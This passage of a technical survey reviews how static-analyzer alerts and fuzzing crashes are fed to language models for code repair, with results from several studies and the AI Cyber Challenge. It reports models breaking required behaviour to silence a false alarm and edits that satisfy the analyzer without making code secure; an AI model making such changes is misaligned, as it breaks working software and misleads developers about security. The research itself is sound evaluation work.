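This was the only rule that helped two of the three models. Steering solved 30 cases and broke two for DeepSeek-V4.1-flash. It solved nine and broke six for Qwen2.5-72B, so the evidence for that model is weak.

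Removing `eval` is harder. A calculator that passes the user's formula to `eval` needs another way to compute the answer, such as a small parser. Qwen2.5-72B solved two of its 63 `eval` cases and broke 23, while DeepSeek-V4.1-flash solved 21 of 33 and broke none. A stronger model can therefore benefit from alerts that require larger changes. Shell commands remained a problem for all three models, however. Fixing them usually means turning one command string into a list of arguments, which fails if the program relied on shell features.

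Semgrep's severity labels were a poor guide. The XML and shell rules both carry its highest label, "error", but the XML rule had the best record across models and the shell rule had a negative result for every model. A loop that forwards the most severe alerts first would give both the same priority.

These results cover few kinds of alert. Only 11 of Semgrep's 225 rules interrupted Steering, and only six did so at least ten times for any model. The solved and broken counts also apply to whole programs, so damage caused by one alert can be counted against the rule behind another.

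### Overcompliance

BaxBench tests each web application from outside the container it runs in. Its specification therefore requires the server to listen on the address 0.0.0.0, which means all network interfaces. Semgrep flags this setting because it can expose a server to strangers. A typical "repair" looks like this:

```python
app.run(host="0.0.0.0", port=5000)      # required by the task, flagged
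app.run(host="127.0.0.1", port=5000)    # no alert, unreachable from outside
```

In 83 cases, the rule interrupted Steering on a task for which the baseline program worked. The models removed the required setting in 79 of them, despite being prompted to put the task first. Lunghi and colleagues call this overcompliance. Developers tend to ignore a false alarm, which leaves the program intact, but the models acted on the alarm and broke the program.

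A server that accepts no outside connections is broken, but it can look more secure because exploits can't reach it. With Steering, the share of DeepSeek-V4.1-flash's applications that an exploit compromised fell from 32.1% to 22.2%, but the share that worked also fell, from 65.9% to 48.0%. A developer's own checks can miss this fault because the changed server still answers requests from the same machine and fails only after deployment.

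Models don't act on every alert. Many RiskyPy tasks require a program that fetches a user-supplied address, which Semgrep also flags. DeepSeek-V4.1-flash kept the flagged behavior in 53.4% of those cases. A prompt that only permits the model to ignore an alert can therefore work, but not reliably. Lunghi and colleagues did not test coding agents, which can run the program and might notice that the server has become unreachable.

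Models are more skeptical when judging code than when writing it. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, asked models whether C and C++ functions were vulnerable and attached fabricated analyzer notes. Some were false alarms, which reported a safety check as missing when it was present. Others were false assurances, which reported a missing check as present. DeepSeek-V4.1-flash disputed 75% of the false alarms but only 39% of the false assurances. Across 11 model configurations, no false alarm significantly reduced accuracy, but false assurances made several models miss real vulnerabilities.

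The two experiments differ in language and in the kind of false alarm, so the contrast is only suggestive. Still, it supports having a model assess an alert before asking it to edit the program. It also suggests caution about telling a model that the analyzer found no problems in the rest of the code, since the model may accept that without checking.

### Analyzer-clean is often not secure

On RiskyPy, Lunghi and colleagues scored the same programs both by the absence of alerts and by the independent judge. They compared four analyzer-guided methods with the baseline on three models, for 12 comparisons in total. The methods were Comment, Steering and two versions of feedback-driven security patching, one using Bandit and the other Semgrep.

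The share of programs that worked and triggered no analyzer alerts rose significantly in all 12 comparisons, by 12.3 to 48.4 percentage points. The share that worked and that the judge rated secure rose significantly in only two comparisons, both with DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, which gained 13.7 points from security patching with Bandit and 11.9 from Steering.

With only 73 tasks, the experiment could have missed small improvements. But across the eight comparisons for the Qwen models, the largest improvement in the judge's ratings was half a percentage point. Comment, for example, raised Qwen2.5-72B's share of working, analyzer-clean programs from 19.2% to 47.9%, while the share of working programs that the judge rated secure went from 34.7% to 35.2%. Scoring this method only with the analyzers that guided it would therefore have shown a large improvement.

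False alarms probably account for part of the gap, because removing them did not make the code safer. In 8.6% to 12.1% of the Steering cases on RiskyPy, depending on the model, the alert disappeared but the program remained insecure.

### Filtering false alarms with models

Analyzers often raise false alarms because they track data too coarsely. *Sifting the Noise* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of a Java program that stores a user's input under one key of a table and a fixed text under another, then retrieves the fixed text and uses it in a system command. The command is safe, but CodeQL and Semgrep both report an injection because they don't distinguish the keys.

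Using several analyzers doesn't solve the problem of false alarms, since they often make the same mistakes. The OWASP Benchmark, a Java test suite, contains 1,325 secure programs, and at least one of four analyzers flagged 1,303 of them. Three of the analyzers agreed on at least 710 of these false alarms.

Xiong and Zhang gave the alerts to coding agents and asked whether each was real. The best combination, the agent program SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4, cut the share of secure programs still flagged from 98.3% to 6.3%, but it also dismissed the alerts on 314 of 1,411 vulnerable programs (22%). It did better on 50 alerts from C and C++ projects, where it recognized 21 of 22 false alarms and wrongly dismissed one real fault. When it could not open other files, its accuracy on these alerts fell from 96% to 44%, so a filter that sees only the flagged lines may perform much worse.

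*Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) studied 433 alerts at the Chinese company Tencent, of which 328 were false. Developers needed 10 to 20 minutes to check each one. The best technique combined a model with static analysis of the path to the suspected fault. It removed 94% to 98% of the false alarms while keeping most of the real bugs. The techniques studied cost 0.1 to 12 cents per alert.

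Wrongly dismissing an alert does more harm than attempting a needless repair, because tests may catch a bad edit, but a weakness that the filter drops never reaches the repair loop. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III*, therefore leave the decision to an analyzer. In their system, EVIDENT, the model only writes a small C program that sets up the flagged code for testing. The analyzer Frama-C then checks whether any input can trigger the reported error, and EVIDENT dismisses the alert only if Frama-C rules the error out. Before dismissing an alert, EVIDENT also checks that the model's program hasn't narrowed the inputs or skipped the path to the fault.

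Li and colleagues used 200 alerts from Android kernel drivers to compare EVIDENT with filters that let the model decide. All the methods in the table used GPT-5.5.

| Method | False alarms removed (of 160) | Real bugs removed (of 40) |
|---|---|---|
| BugLens, a filter built around a model | 127 | 14 |
| Codex, a coding agent | 124 | 18 |
| Codex, told to avoid dismissing real bugs | 123 | 11 |
| EVIDENT | 102 | 0 |

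One of the bugs shows how a plausible explanation can mislead. A driver checked that a number was no greater than 16, then used it as the limit of a loop. The check looked sufficient, but the number had 64 bits and the loop limit had only 32, so a large negative number could pass the check and become 17 when the program shortened it. The loop then wrote past the end of an array. An earlier model-based filter and human reviewers had both missed the bug.

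EVIDENT has a narrower use than a general filter because it handles only C code and took about ten minutes per alert, at a cost of about 50 cents. Its checks catch common mistakes in the model's test program but don't prove that the program preserves every dangerous path. It missed none of 40 bugs, which is strong evidence that it keeps real bugs but not a guarantee.

Asking a model to check each alert in a separate call is cheaper but can discard correct alerts. When Liu and Gao had deepseek-chat verify warnings individually, it rejected 79% of the false ones but also 45% of the correct ones. *ZeroFalse* (2025) describes a filter that gives the model more evidence before it classifies each CodeQL alert, adding the data flow behind the alert and instructions specific to its CWE number.

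Developers can also correct the rule itself, which, unlike a model, gives the same result every time it runs on the same code. *An Empirical Analysis of CodeQL False Positives and Query Refinements* (2026) reports that refined queries for Java removed over 80% of the false alarms the researchers had reviewed and kept 87.5% of the known real findings. Across the full set of alerts, the refined queries removed only 15.8% of the false alarms, so refinement mostly helps with patterns someone has already studied.

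### A selection procedure

The evidence supports four steps, although nobody has tested them together.

1. Drop alerts that contradict the specification. Before the loop starts, a developer can list the behavior that the task or the deployment requires, and a script can withhold the matching alerts. Lunghi and colleagues recommend filtering such alerts because the instruction in their prompt failed, but they did not test a filter. A withheld alert may still describe a real risk. A program that must fetch addresses supplied by users, for instance, needs a safe way to do so, and a person should decide what that is.

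2. Remove likely false alarms. Researchers have tested this on existing code, with the results above, but not as a way to improve the repair of newly generated programs. If an analyzer can't rule out the reported error, the safer choice is usually to keep the alert and rely on tests to reject a harmful edit.

3. Prefer alerts with a local fix, especially if the model is weak. This follows from the results by rule, but Lunghi and colleagues did not run a loop that forwarded only those alerts. A related experiment at Google gives some support. Cambronero, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *Abstain and Validate*, had a model read each bug report and predict whether a repair agent would succeed, using guidelines such as whether to expect a simple, localized fix. Skipping the unpromising bugs raised the success rate per attempt from 11% to 21%. The agent did not become better at repair; it attempted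 fewer hopeless cases. The test covered 174 bugs that people had reported, and no analyzer alerts.

4. Let the model contest an alert with reasons. Lunghi and colleagues propose that the model should either fix the code or justify the flagged behavior by pointing to the specification. They have not tested this, but Joos, Bouzenia and Pradel (2025), in *CodeCureAgent*, tested a similar procedure on 1,000 alerts from the analyzer SonarQube in Java projects.

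CodeCureAgent, which ran on GPT-4.1 mini, first searches the project for evidence. It must then decide, giving reasons, whether the rule applies, whether the developer might have broken it on purpose, and whether a fix is possible without breaking the program. After that, it either repairs the code or adds a marker that suppresses the alert. In one project, SonarQube recommended deleting a field that seemed unused, but an external library was using the field to generate code, so deleting it would have broken the program.

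Joos and colleagues checked 291 of the decisions by hand. The agent was right on 186 of the 191 alerts it accepted and 81 of the 100 it rejected. Almost one in five rejections was wrong, which is a reason to keep rejected alerts on record instead of deleting them. Only about 3% of the 1,000 alerts concerned security, and most of the rest were about code style and maintainability, so the error rate for security alerts could be quite different.

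## Writing an alert into a revision prompt

A repair loop can copy an analyzer's alert into the revision prompt unchanged, or it can add an explanation, suggested fixes, other alerts and a record of earlier attempts. Researchers have tested some of these choices, mostly on models from 2023 and 2024.

### One alert in three forms

The function below counts the rows of a database table. It follows an example in *Can LLMs Patch Security Issues?* by Alrashedy, Aljasser and colleagues (2023).

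```python
def get_total_rows(db_path, table_name):
    connection = sqlite3.connect(db_path)
    cursor = connection.cursor()
    cursor.execute("SELECT COUNT(*) FROM {}".format(table_name))
    return cursor.fetchone()[0]
```

The prompt can contain Bandit's raw alert:

```
B608: Possible SQL injection vector through string-based query construction.
Line 4
```

It can contain an explanation, which a model writes from the alert and the code:

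```
Line 4 inserts table_name into the text of an SQL command. If the name comes
from an untrusted user, it can contain SQL that the database will execute.
Use a parameterized query, so that the database treats the name as data.
```

Or it can place the message inside the code, next to the flagged line:

```
    cursor = connection.cursor()
    Possible SQL injection vector through string-based query construction.
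    [start issue]
    cursor.execute("SELECT COUNT(*) FROM {}".format(table_name))
    [end issue]
```

The explanation sounds helpful, but its advice is wrong for this function. A placeholder can stand for a value, such as a student's name, but not for the name of a table. GPT-4 gave the same advice when Alrashedy and colleagues had it explain this alert. Blyth, Licorish and colleagues (2025), in *Static Analysis as a Feedback Loop*, show GPT-4o applying it to a nearly identical function:

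```python
cursor.execute("SELECT COUNT(*) FROM ?", (table_name,))
```

SQLite rejects this command. GPT-4o's function caught the error, printed it and returned nothing, so it could never count any rows. Blyth and colleagues still describe the injection alert as resolved, because the line no longer builds a query from strings.

One sound fix is to compare `table_name` with a list of permitted tables before building the query. Bandit would still flag that version because the code builds the query from strings. A loop that stops when Bandit reports no issues would therefore accept the broken function and keep revising the secure one.

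### Pointing out the fault

Even a raw alert gives a model information that it often can't work out on its own. Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues had four open models write C programs for 100 small tasks in *Helping LLMs Improve Code Generation Using Feedback from Testing and Static Analysis* (2024). They kept the 89 tasks for which every model's program compiled and checked those programs with Infer, a static analyzer from Meta. Infer raised 44 alerts, mostly about memory, such as using a pointer that may be null.

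The models first had to find these faults without seeing the alerts. Llama 3 70B recognized only 5 of 25, counting repeated faults of one type in the same file as one. Gemma 7B recognized 23, but only because it answered "yes" to most questions, including those about code without faults.

Each repair prompt contained the task, the program and one alert, with the alert's type, severity and line. It also contained standing advice for each type of fault, such as to free any memory the program had allocated. After up to six rounds, Llama 3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B had each removed 39 of the 44 alerts, and Llama 3 8B had removed 29. Llama 3 70B could therefore fix many faults it had failed to find.

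Infer both supplied the alerts and scored the repairs. Five of the 44 alerts were false alarms, and removing these also counted as a success. Programs that gave wrong answers were harder to repair, and the best model corrected 92 of the 155 when given reports of failed tests.

Dolcetti and colleagues also tried asking the models to reason step by step before repairing the code. This didn't help and sometimes made the results worse, so they left the instruction out. The models they tested date from 2023 and 2024 and, unlike many current models, were not trained to reason at length before answering.

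### Adding an explanation

Yan, Vaidya and colleagues (2025), in *Guiding AI to Fix Its Own Flaws*, compared raw and explained alerts directly. Eight models, the strongest of them GPT-4o, wrote Python programs for three benchmarks in which each task invites a particular weakness. When CodeQL raised alerts, the model received one of three kinds of feedback:

- CodeQL's own message, with the line and column
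- An explanation by GPT-4o of why the code was unsafe and how to correct it
- An explanation that the model had written itself from CodeQL's message

The table shows how the share of programs with the targeted weakness changed, in percentage points, averaged over the eight models. CodeQL also did the scoring.

| Benchmark | Tasks | CodeQL's message | GPT-4o's explanation | Own explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
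| SecCodePLT | 1,071 | −1.7 | −2.9 | −1.6 |
| SecurityEval | 121 | −4.7 | −5.8 | −2.0 |
| CyberSecEval | 321 | −5.5 | −4.2 | −4.9 |

GPT-4o's explanations improved on the raw message by about one percentage point on the first two benchmarks, or roughly one program per model on SecurityEval. On CyberSecEval, they did slightly worse than the raw message. Most of the benefit came from the alert itself, even for GPT-4o, the strongest model. Its rate on SecCodePLT fell from 15.0% to 9.7% with the raw message and to 7.7% with an explanation.

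Some weaker models did much worse with the longer text. On CyberSecEval, 18.7% of StarCoder2-15B's programs still had the targeted weakness after the model received an explanation, compared with 11.8% after the raw message. Programs in this benchmark tend to have several weaknesses, so the explanations were longer, at about 300 words, and asked for several changes at once. Yan and colleagues suspect that weaker models made only some of the changes. The explanations may also have been less accurate on this benchmark. A manual check found over 98% of 160 explanations correct, but it didn't include any from CyberSecEval.

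A model needs to understand an alert to explain it usefully to itself. Before any repair, 24.0% of Llama 3.1 8B's SecurityEval programs had the targeted weakness. The raw message cut this to 19.0% and GPT-4o's explanation cut it to 15.7%, but Llama's own explanation raised it to 27.1%. GPT-3.5's own explanations, however, worked about as well for it as GPT-4o's. GPT-4o did equally well with both kinds of explanation on two benchmarks, but it wrote the explanations in both cases, so this is weak evidence for self-explanation in general.

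One repair shows what a good explanation can contribute. A program unpacked an archive into the folder `/tmp/`, and an attacker could use file names such as `../../x` to write outside it. CodeQL's message warned only that "accessing paths influenced by users" can expose unexpected resources. The model responded by tidying the file names:

```python
member.name = os.path.normpath(member.name).lstrip("/")
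```

This removes a slash at the start of a name but leaves `../../x` unchanged. The explained version of the alert described the attack and the requirement that every extracted file stay inside the folder. With that version, the model wrote code that checked each destination before extracting anything, which fixed the fault.

Yan and colleagues conclude that explanations help most when a fix is confined to a few lines, but their results by weakness don't clearly support this. On SecCodePLT, explanations lowered the rate by a further 2.2 points for cross-site scripting and 0.4 for operating-system command injection, both of which they class as local fixes, and by a further 2.0 points for unsafe XML parsing, which they class as harder. They also didn't test whether the repaired programs still worked.

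An explanation of the wrong weakness can make code less secure. In a separate experiment, the models listed likely weaknesses before writing any code and then received their own lists as hints. The share of programs containing the weakness targeted by a SecurityEval task fell by an average of 14.7 percentage points when the list named and accurately described that weakness, but rose by 3.4 points when the list left it out.

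Fixed advice for each rule takes less work than a new explanation for every alert. Dolcetti and colleagues put such advice in their prompt, and Steering, described in the previous section, adds a prepared recommendation to each alert. A person can check this advice once, before the loop runs. However, it covers exceptions such as the table name above only if its author foresaw them.

### Proposing several fixes

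Feedback-driven security patching, the method that Alrashedy and colleagues introduced in 2023, has the model suggest several different fixes before it changes the code. It works as follows:

1. The model writes a program from a description. If running it produces an error, the model receives the error message and corrects the program.
2. Bandit scans the program and produces a report.
3. The model reads the program and the report and proposes several solutions in words.
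4. The model receives the program with one of these solutions and revises the code. Bandit scans the result.
5. If Bandit still raises an alert, the model tries again, up to a fixed number of times per solution, and then moves on to the next solution.
6. The process ends when Bandit finds nothing or when the model has used up all its attempts.

For the row-counting function, GPT-4 proposed a parameterized query, a list of permitted table names, and a query-building library. The parameterized query would fail, as shown above, but the list is sound. Proposing several fixes therefore gives the loop a chance to recover from a bad suggestion, but only if its final check can distinguish good fixes from bad ones, which Bandit can't do here.

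Alrashedy and colleagues tested the method on PythonSecurityEval, a set of 470 tasks they collected from Stack Overflow. The table shows the percentage of GPT-4's programs that each analyzer flagged.

| Feedback | Bandit | CodeQL |
|---|---|---|
| No revision | 40.2 | 17.9 |
| Model asked to find and fix any security issue | 25.1 | 9.6 |
| Model's own written critique | 24.8 | 8.7 |
| Bandit's report | 9.3 | 9.1 |
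| Bandit's report, explained by the model | 8.7 | 8.5 |
| Feedback-driven security patching | 7.4 | 7.7 |

Using Bandit's report made a large difference by Bandit's count, but by CodeQL's count it did no better than the model's own critique. The full method beat that critique by only one point on CodeQL's count, or about five programs. CodeQL's count is the better guide because Bandit's output also supplied the feedback and determined when to stop.

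The size of the improvement is easy to misreport. A journal version by Alrashedy and colleagues, *Leveraging Static Analysis for Feedback-Driven Security Patching in LLM-Generated Code* (2025), reports reductions of up to 33% as measured by Bandit and 12% as measured by CodeQL. The 2023 results contain reductions of about that size, but in percentage points. Blyth and colleagues credit the earlier work with a 30.8% reduction in issues flagged by CodeQL. In the 2023 results, when GPT-4 received the plain Bandit report, the reduction was 30.8 percentage points as measured by Bandit and 8.8 as measured by CodeQL.

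Trying several solutions helped a little. Bandit flagged 7.4% of the final programs when the method tried several solutions and 10.0% when it tried only one, which was no better than the 9.3% with Bandit's plain report. Some of the benefit may come from having more attempts, since each is another chance to produce code that Bandit doesn't flag.

Alrashedy and colleagues examined 30 of GPT-4's cases by hand. In all seven that remained unfixed, the model had proposed a valid solution but failed to implement it. Three of these were SQL injections, and the other four involved library calls that can let an attacker run system commands.

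The method runs no functional tests after the first step, and Alrashedy and colleagues acknowledge that a repair could break the program. This may explain why DeepSeek-V4.1-flash produced so few working, secure programs on BaxBench when using the method.

### Sending several alerts at once

Blyth and colleagues added tests and used a different prompt. Their loop runs Bandit for security and Pylint for style and likely errors, then gives each finding a weight. A Bandit alert counts 30, 20 or 10 depending on its severity, and a Pylint finding counts 3. The fitness of a program is

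```
fitness = -(sum of the weights)   if the program passes all its tests
fitness = -infinity               if it fails any test
```

Each round then has four steps:

1. The loop selects a few findings, favoring those with higher weights.
2. It inserts each message into the code at the flagged line, as in the third form of the example alert. If the program failed a test, the prompt also includes details of the failure.
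3. GPT-4o returns a complete new program and may change any part of it.
4. The loop keeps the new program if its fitness is at least as high as before. If both versions fail the tests, it keeps the one with the lower total weight.

For example, a working program with one medium-severity Bandit alert and two Pylint findings has a fitness of −26. A revision that removes the alert but adds three Pylint findings raises the fitness to −15, so the loop accepts it. The loop rejects a version that has no findings but newly fails a test.

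The weights would also let the loop accept a revision that fixes seven Pylint style findings but introduces a medium-severity security alert, because the seven findings total 21 and the alert counts only 20. Blyth and colleagues describe the weights as preliminary. A stricter rule would reject any revision that adds a security alert, however much it improved the style.

The loop ran for up to ten rounds on PythonSecurityEval with different numbers of findings per prompt. The table shows the percentage of programs with at least one Bandit alert, the percentage with at least one Pylint style finding, and the percentage that passed their tests, before and after the loop.

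| Findings per prompt | Bandit alert | Style finding | Passes tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43.8 → 15.3 | 85.6 → 32.6 | 36.8 → 47.5 |
| 2 | 45.1 → 13.4 | 85.9 → 18.2 | 36.7 → 46.6 |
| 3 | 42.7 → 13.8 | 87.0 → 13.6 | 35.7 → 46.6 |
| 5 | 44.6 → 14.9 | 85.8 → 11.4 | 37.2 → 47.5 |
| All | 44.7 → 14.3 | 84.2 → 12.3 | 38.2 → 47.8 |

The number of findings per prompt hardly affected security. With only one, many style problems remained, probably because the loop dealt with security first and then ran out of rounds. Blyth and colleagues recommend three to five, but sending all findings at once worked about as well on these short programs. With fewer rounds, the order of the findings would matter more, because the loop might never reach the last ones.

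Bandit again supplied both the feedback and the security score, so these results don't show how many programs became secure. More than half of the programs still failed their tests after ten rounds. The test condition didn't protect the more than 60% of programs that failed from the start, because the loop could replace one broken version with another. About 5% of the revisions introduced new security alerts.

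The experiment didn't compare messages inside the code with a separate list, so it's unknown whether placing them in the code helps. Kadam, who re-tested this loop in 2026, lists several other formats in a review of earlier systems. A system by Abtahi and Azim gives the model a table of findings from the analyzer SonarQube, along with retrieved reference material. CORE, by Wadhwa and colleagues, adds the rule's description and recommended steps for the fix. It generates ten candidates with GPT-3.5 in a single pass, then ranks them with GPT-4. Kadam warns against comparing these systems' reported results because the systems use different tools, models and checks.

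Other loops also combine security with general code quality. *Guided code generation with large language models and static code* describes one that returns SonarQube's findings on security, quality and maintainability to the model for up to five rounds, or until the number of issues falls below a set threshold. *LLMLOOP* (2026), a framework for Java, includes the more common loops for compiler errors and failed tests, and adds loops for static-analysis findings and automatically generated tests.

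### How much code to show and how much to change

Dolcetti, Alrashedy, Blyth, Yan and their colleagues all sent the model the complete program, which is practical when the program is a single function. None of them tested how much surrounding code the model needs. In a large project, the flagged line may be far from where user input enters the program. The coding agent that Xiong and Zhang used to filter alerts became much less accurate when it couldn't open other files, and a repair model probably needs the same context. For a data-flow alert, a sensible minimum is the code at both ends of the path and any checks in between. The task description also belongs in the prompt, since the code alone may not show whether the program needs the flagged behavior.

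Revision prompts usually ask for a complete new program, which a script can run without merging edits. A complete rewrite can also change several places at once. The successful repair of the archive program, for example, needed a new check before the flagged line, so a request to edit only that line might have prevented the repair. However, the model may also alter code unrelated to the alert. Comment and Steering fall between complete rewrites and small edits, because they keep the code before the deleted part and regenerate the rest. None of these experiments compared complete rewrites with small edits while keeping everything else the same.

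### Keeping failed attempts in view

A revision prompt normally includes the faulty program, which can lead a model to repeat the mistake. A longer prompt may also change the answer regardless of what the added text means. *Falsification, Not Exposure* (İşcan, 2026) separated these effects with a placebo, a message that looks like feedback but contains no information about the fault.

İşcan tested three very small models, with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, on two benchmarks of short Python tasks. The experiment covered 290 combinations of model and task in which eight earlier attempts had all failed. For each combination, the model made four more attempts with each of five prompts. The facts in the table were up to six failed tests, with their inputs and expected outputs. The placebo replaced them with the same number of general statements about what a good program should do.

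| Added to the task description | Solved, of 290 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 26 |
| Failed program and facts | 26 |
| Facts only | 15 |
| Failed program and placebo | 11 |
| Failed program only | 8 |

The facts did better than the placebo in the same kind of prompt, so the content of the feedback mattered as well as its presence. But the full feedback only matched a fresh start, which needed a much shorter prompt. Showing the failed program alone was significantly worse than showing nothing. İşcan's interpretation is that the facts offset the harm done by showing the failed program.

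The evidence that the facts themselves help is limited. In a separate sample of 60 combinations, the placebo did better than the facts. In follow-up experiments on programs that had already passed at least a third of the visible tests, showing the models their own code and records of its execution worked no better than placebos. The feedback came from failed tests, so the results may not carry over to analyzer alerts. Much larger models may also be less easily misled by their own mistakes.

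The experiment still suggests a way to check any revision prompt. A developer can run the loop with the real alert, with a general security reminder of similar length, and with a fresh request that leaves out the old program. If the real alert gives no better results than the other two, rewording it probably isn't the best use of effort.

### What newer models change

GPT-4 was a leading model in 2023 and GPT-4o in 2024, but current models write and repair code far better. Experiments on these newer models give little reason to expect much from wording alone. In the 2026 comparison by Lunghi and colleagues, described in the previous section, feedback-driven security patching helped DeepSeek-V4.1-flash on RiskyPy but seriously hurt its results on BaxBench.

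## Repairing crashes found by fuzzing

Unlike an analyzer's alert, a crash is a real failure, and the loop can rerun the crashing input on each candidate fix. One run isn't always enough. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, describe a fault in the Linux component systemd that crashed only on the second run, so systems that tried the input once threw it away. A crash also gives the model more information than an alert does:

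- The crashing input shows what data makes the program fail.
- The sanitizer report names the type of error and the block of memory involved.
- The call stack lists the functions that were running at the moment of the crash and the line each had reached.

### Reading a sanitizer report

The following code comes from a JSON parser in shadowsocks-libev, an open-source network proxy. Kim, Min and colleagues (2026), in *PATCHISLAND*, print it with the patch that their system wrote. When the parser meets the letter `t`, it checks that the input continues with the rest of the word `true`:

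```c
case 't':
    if ((end - state.ptr) < 3 || *(++ state.ptr) != 'r' ||
        *(++ state.ptr) != 'u' || *(++ state.ptr) != 'e')
        goto e_unknown_value;
```

Here `state.ptr` points to the `t`, and `end` points just past the last byte of the input. The word `true` has four letters, but the first condition requires only three remaining bytes. If the input is `tru`, the parser matches all three letters and then reads a fourth byte that isn't part of the input.

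AddressSanitizer, a widely used sanitizer for memory errors, stops the program at that point. Its report would look roughly like this, with some details left out:

```
ERROR: AddressSanitizer: heap-buffer-overflow on address 0x602000000013
READ of size 1 at 0x602000000013
    #0 in json_parse_ex json.c:603
    #1 in LLVMFuzzerTestOneInput fuzz_json.c:14
0x602000000013 is located 0 bytes after 3-byte region
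    [0x602000000010,0x602000000013)
allocated by:
    #0 in malloc
    #1 in LLVMFuzzerTestOneInput fuzz_json.c:11
```

The top line gives the type of error, an access outside a block of memory that the program had requested while running. The next line shows that the program read one byte. A write would usually be more serious because it could change other data.

The two numbered lines below are the call stack, most recent call first. The parser function `json_parse_ex` failed at line 603. It was called by the fuzzing program, a short piece of code that passes each generated input to the parser.

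The report then gives the address's position relative to the nearest block of memory. That block was three bytes long, and the program read the byte immediately after it, which suggests that a length check is off by one. The last lines show where the program requested the block.

A repair prompt built from this report might read:

```
Here is the function json_parse_ex: [source code]
The program crashes on this 3-byte input: tru
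AddressSanitizer printed this report: [the report above]
Find the cause of the crash and rewrite the function to remove it. The cause
may lie outside the functions in the call stack. Valid input must still work
as before. Reply with the complete function.
```

The fix is to change the 3 to a 4. The parser had the same bug in its handling of `false` and `null`, but the fuzzer had not triggered it there. The patch that Kim and colleagues print corrects all three. A patch for `true` alone would have passed the rerun, but the program would still have crashed on the input `fals`.

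### When the crash site is not the cause

A call stack contains only functions that have not yet finished. If a function damages some data and returns, and another function later fails on that data, only the second one appears in the report.

*PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a crash in mruby, a small implementation of Ruby that compiles programs to bytecode and then runs them in an interpreter. When a call has 15 or more arguments, the compiler should pack them into an array. In one case it checked for the wrong number and left 15 arguments unpacked. The interpreter reads the arguments from an array when the count is 15, so it treated an ordinary value as the array's address. The crash report pointed to the interpreter, but the mistake was in the compiler, which had already finished running.

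In the Linux kernel, the function that crashes is seldom the one that developers repair. *Beyond Crash-to-Patch* (Bai and Zhang, 2026) compared the crash site with the accepted fix for 4,986 bugs. Developers made 77.5% of the fixes in the file where the crash occurred, but only 3.1% in the same function and 3.7% in a different subsystem. A repair prompt for the kernel therefore needs at least the whole file where the crash occurred.

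Even so, coding agents tend to patch functions in the call stack. Shen and colleagues had OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol, repair 300 C and C++ vulnerabilities from the benchmark SEC-bench. Codex changed a function in the call stack in 81% of its patches. Among the 92 tasks where the developers' own fix lay outside the stack, 64% of its patches still did so. Many of these edits may stop the crash without fixing the underlying fault.

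Some failures, such as infinite loops, produce almost no call stack. The program doesn't crash, so the fuzzer stops it after a time limit, and in Java this usually prints no stack at all. Kim and colleagues run the input again and record 30 stacks while the program hangs. Functions that keep reappearing in these stacks show the model where the loop is.

### FuzzingBrain's repair loop

*All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain* (Sheng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes FuzzingBrain, a system that finds and repairs vulnerabilities in C and Java programs without human help. The team built it for DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, where it came fourth. Language models write most of its crashing inputs. In practice rounds, the ordinary fuzzer that ran alongside them contributed only one or two.

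Once it has a crash, the system works as follows:

1. A model reads the crash report and lists the functions that may need repair. If a recent change introduced the fault, the model also receives that change.
2. A separate analysis service looks up the full source code and location of each function.
3. The model rewrites the functions. A script puts the new versions into the project and saves the difference as a patch.
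4. The script compiles the project.
5. It runs the known crashing inputs again, with the sanitizers switched on.
6. It runs the project's functional tests, if there are any.
7. If any step fails, the compiler error, the rejected patch or the fuzzer's output goes into the conversation, and the model tries again.

The loop ends when a patch passes every check or the model reaches its limit on attempts or time. If one model fails, the next one on a list takes over. The list includes models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

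Sheng and colleagues consider the choice of functions the most critical step, since the model can't repair code it doesn't receive. So they run several versions of the loop at once. One uses the functions the model chooses, another uses every function in the recent change, and others combine the two lists. After a failed repair, one version also tells the model which branches the program took. Another adds example patches for the same kind of error. Sheng and colleagues don't report how much each addition helped.

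Each repair attempt requires rebuilding the project, which often takes minutes. For a single vulnerability, one machine may run 20 to 30 repair processes in parallel, each with its own copy of the code.

If FuzzingBrain has found no crashing input after half the available time, a model picks out suspicious functions and patches them anyway. The system then fuzzes the patched program for 60 seconds and accepts the patch if nothing crashes. This is a much weaker check, because the original program might also have run for 60 seconds without crashing.

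In the competition, FuzzingBrain found 28 vulnerabilities and patched 14. Its gate failed badly when a missing argument in one function call crashed the Python repair processes without warning, and the system submitted many patches that it had never tested on the known crashing inputs. Zhang and colleagues count only 23.3% of its submitted patches as correct, compared with 83.8% for the winning system. They also suggest another cause, since most of the bad patches came in bursts on one or two projects. Either way, a gate should reject a candidate fix when a check fails to run, just as it does when the check fails.

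### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, a research agency of the US Department of Defense, held the final of the AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025. Seven teams entered systems that had to find and patch vulnerabilities without human help for about 143 hours. The organizers had planted 63 vulnerabilities in real open-source projects, and the systems could also earn points for previously unknown faults.

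DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) gives these totals for all the teams together:

| | Found | Patched |
|---|---|---|
| Planted vulnerabilities (63) | 54 | 43 |
| Previously unknown vulnerabilities | 18 | 11 |

The systems found 86% of the planted vulnerabilities and patched 68%. DARPA first reported 70 planted vulnerabilities and later corrected the number, so the percentages in older accounts are lower. Zhang and colleagues have since counted 25 previously unknown vulnerabilities, 12 of them patched.

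The teams submitted patches in 45 minutes on average, and each successful task cost about $152. According to the presentation slides from the challenge (AIxCC), these tasks included finding a crashing input or correctly judging an analyzer's report, as well as patching. Together the teams spent $359,000 on computing and models, including $82,000 on models.

The organizers tested each patch on the crashing inputs that all the teams had submitted for the same vulnerability, so it had to stop more than the crash its own system had found. Afterwards, they reviewed the patches by hand.

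Simpler agents could make many of the repairs. Zhang and colleagues gave the crashing inputs and sanitizer reports to two of them, Claude Code and a basic repair loop, both running Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Between them, they correctly patched 36 of the 63 vulnerabilities. Most of these had a familiar fix, such as adding a missing bounds check, and the report directly identified the cause.

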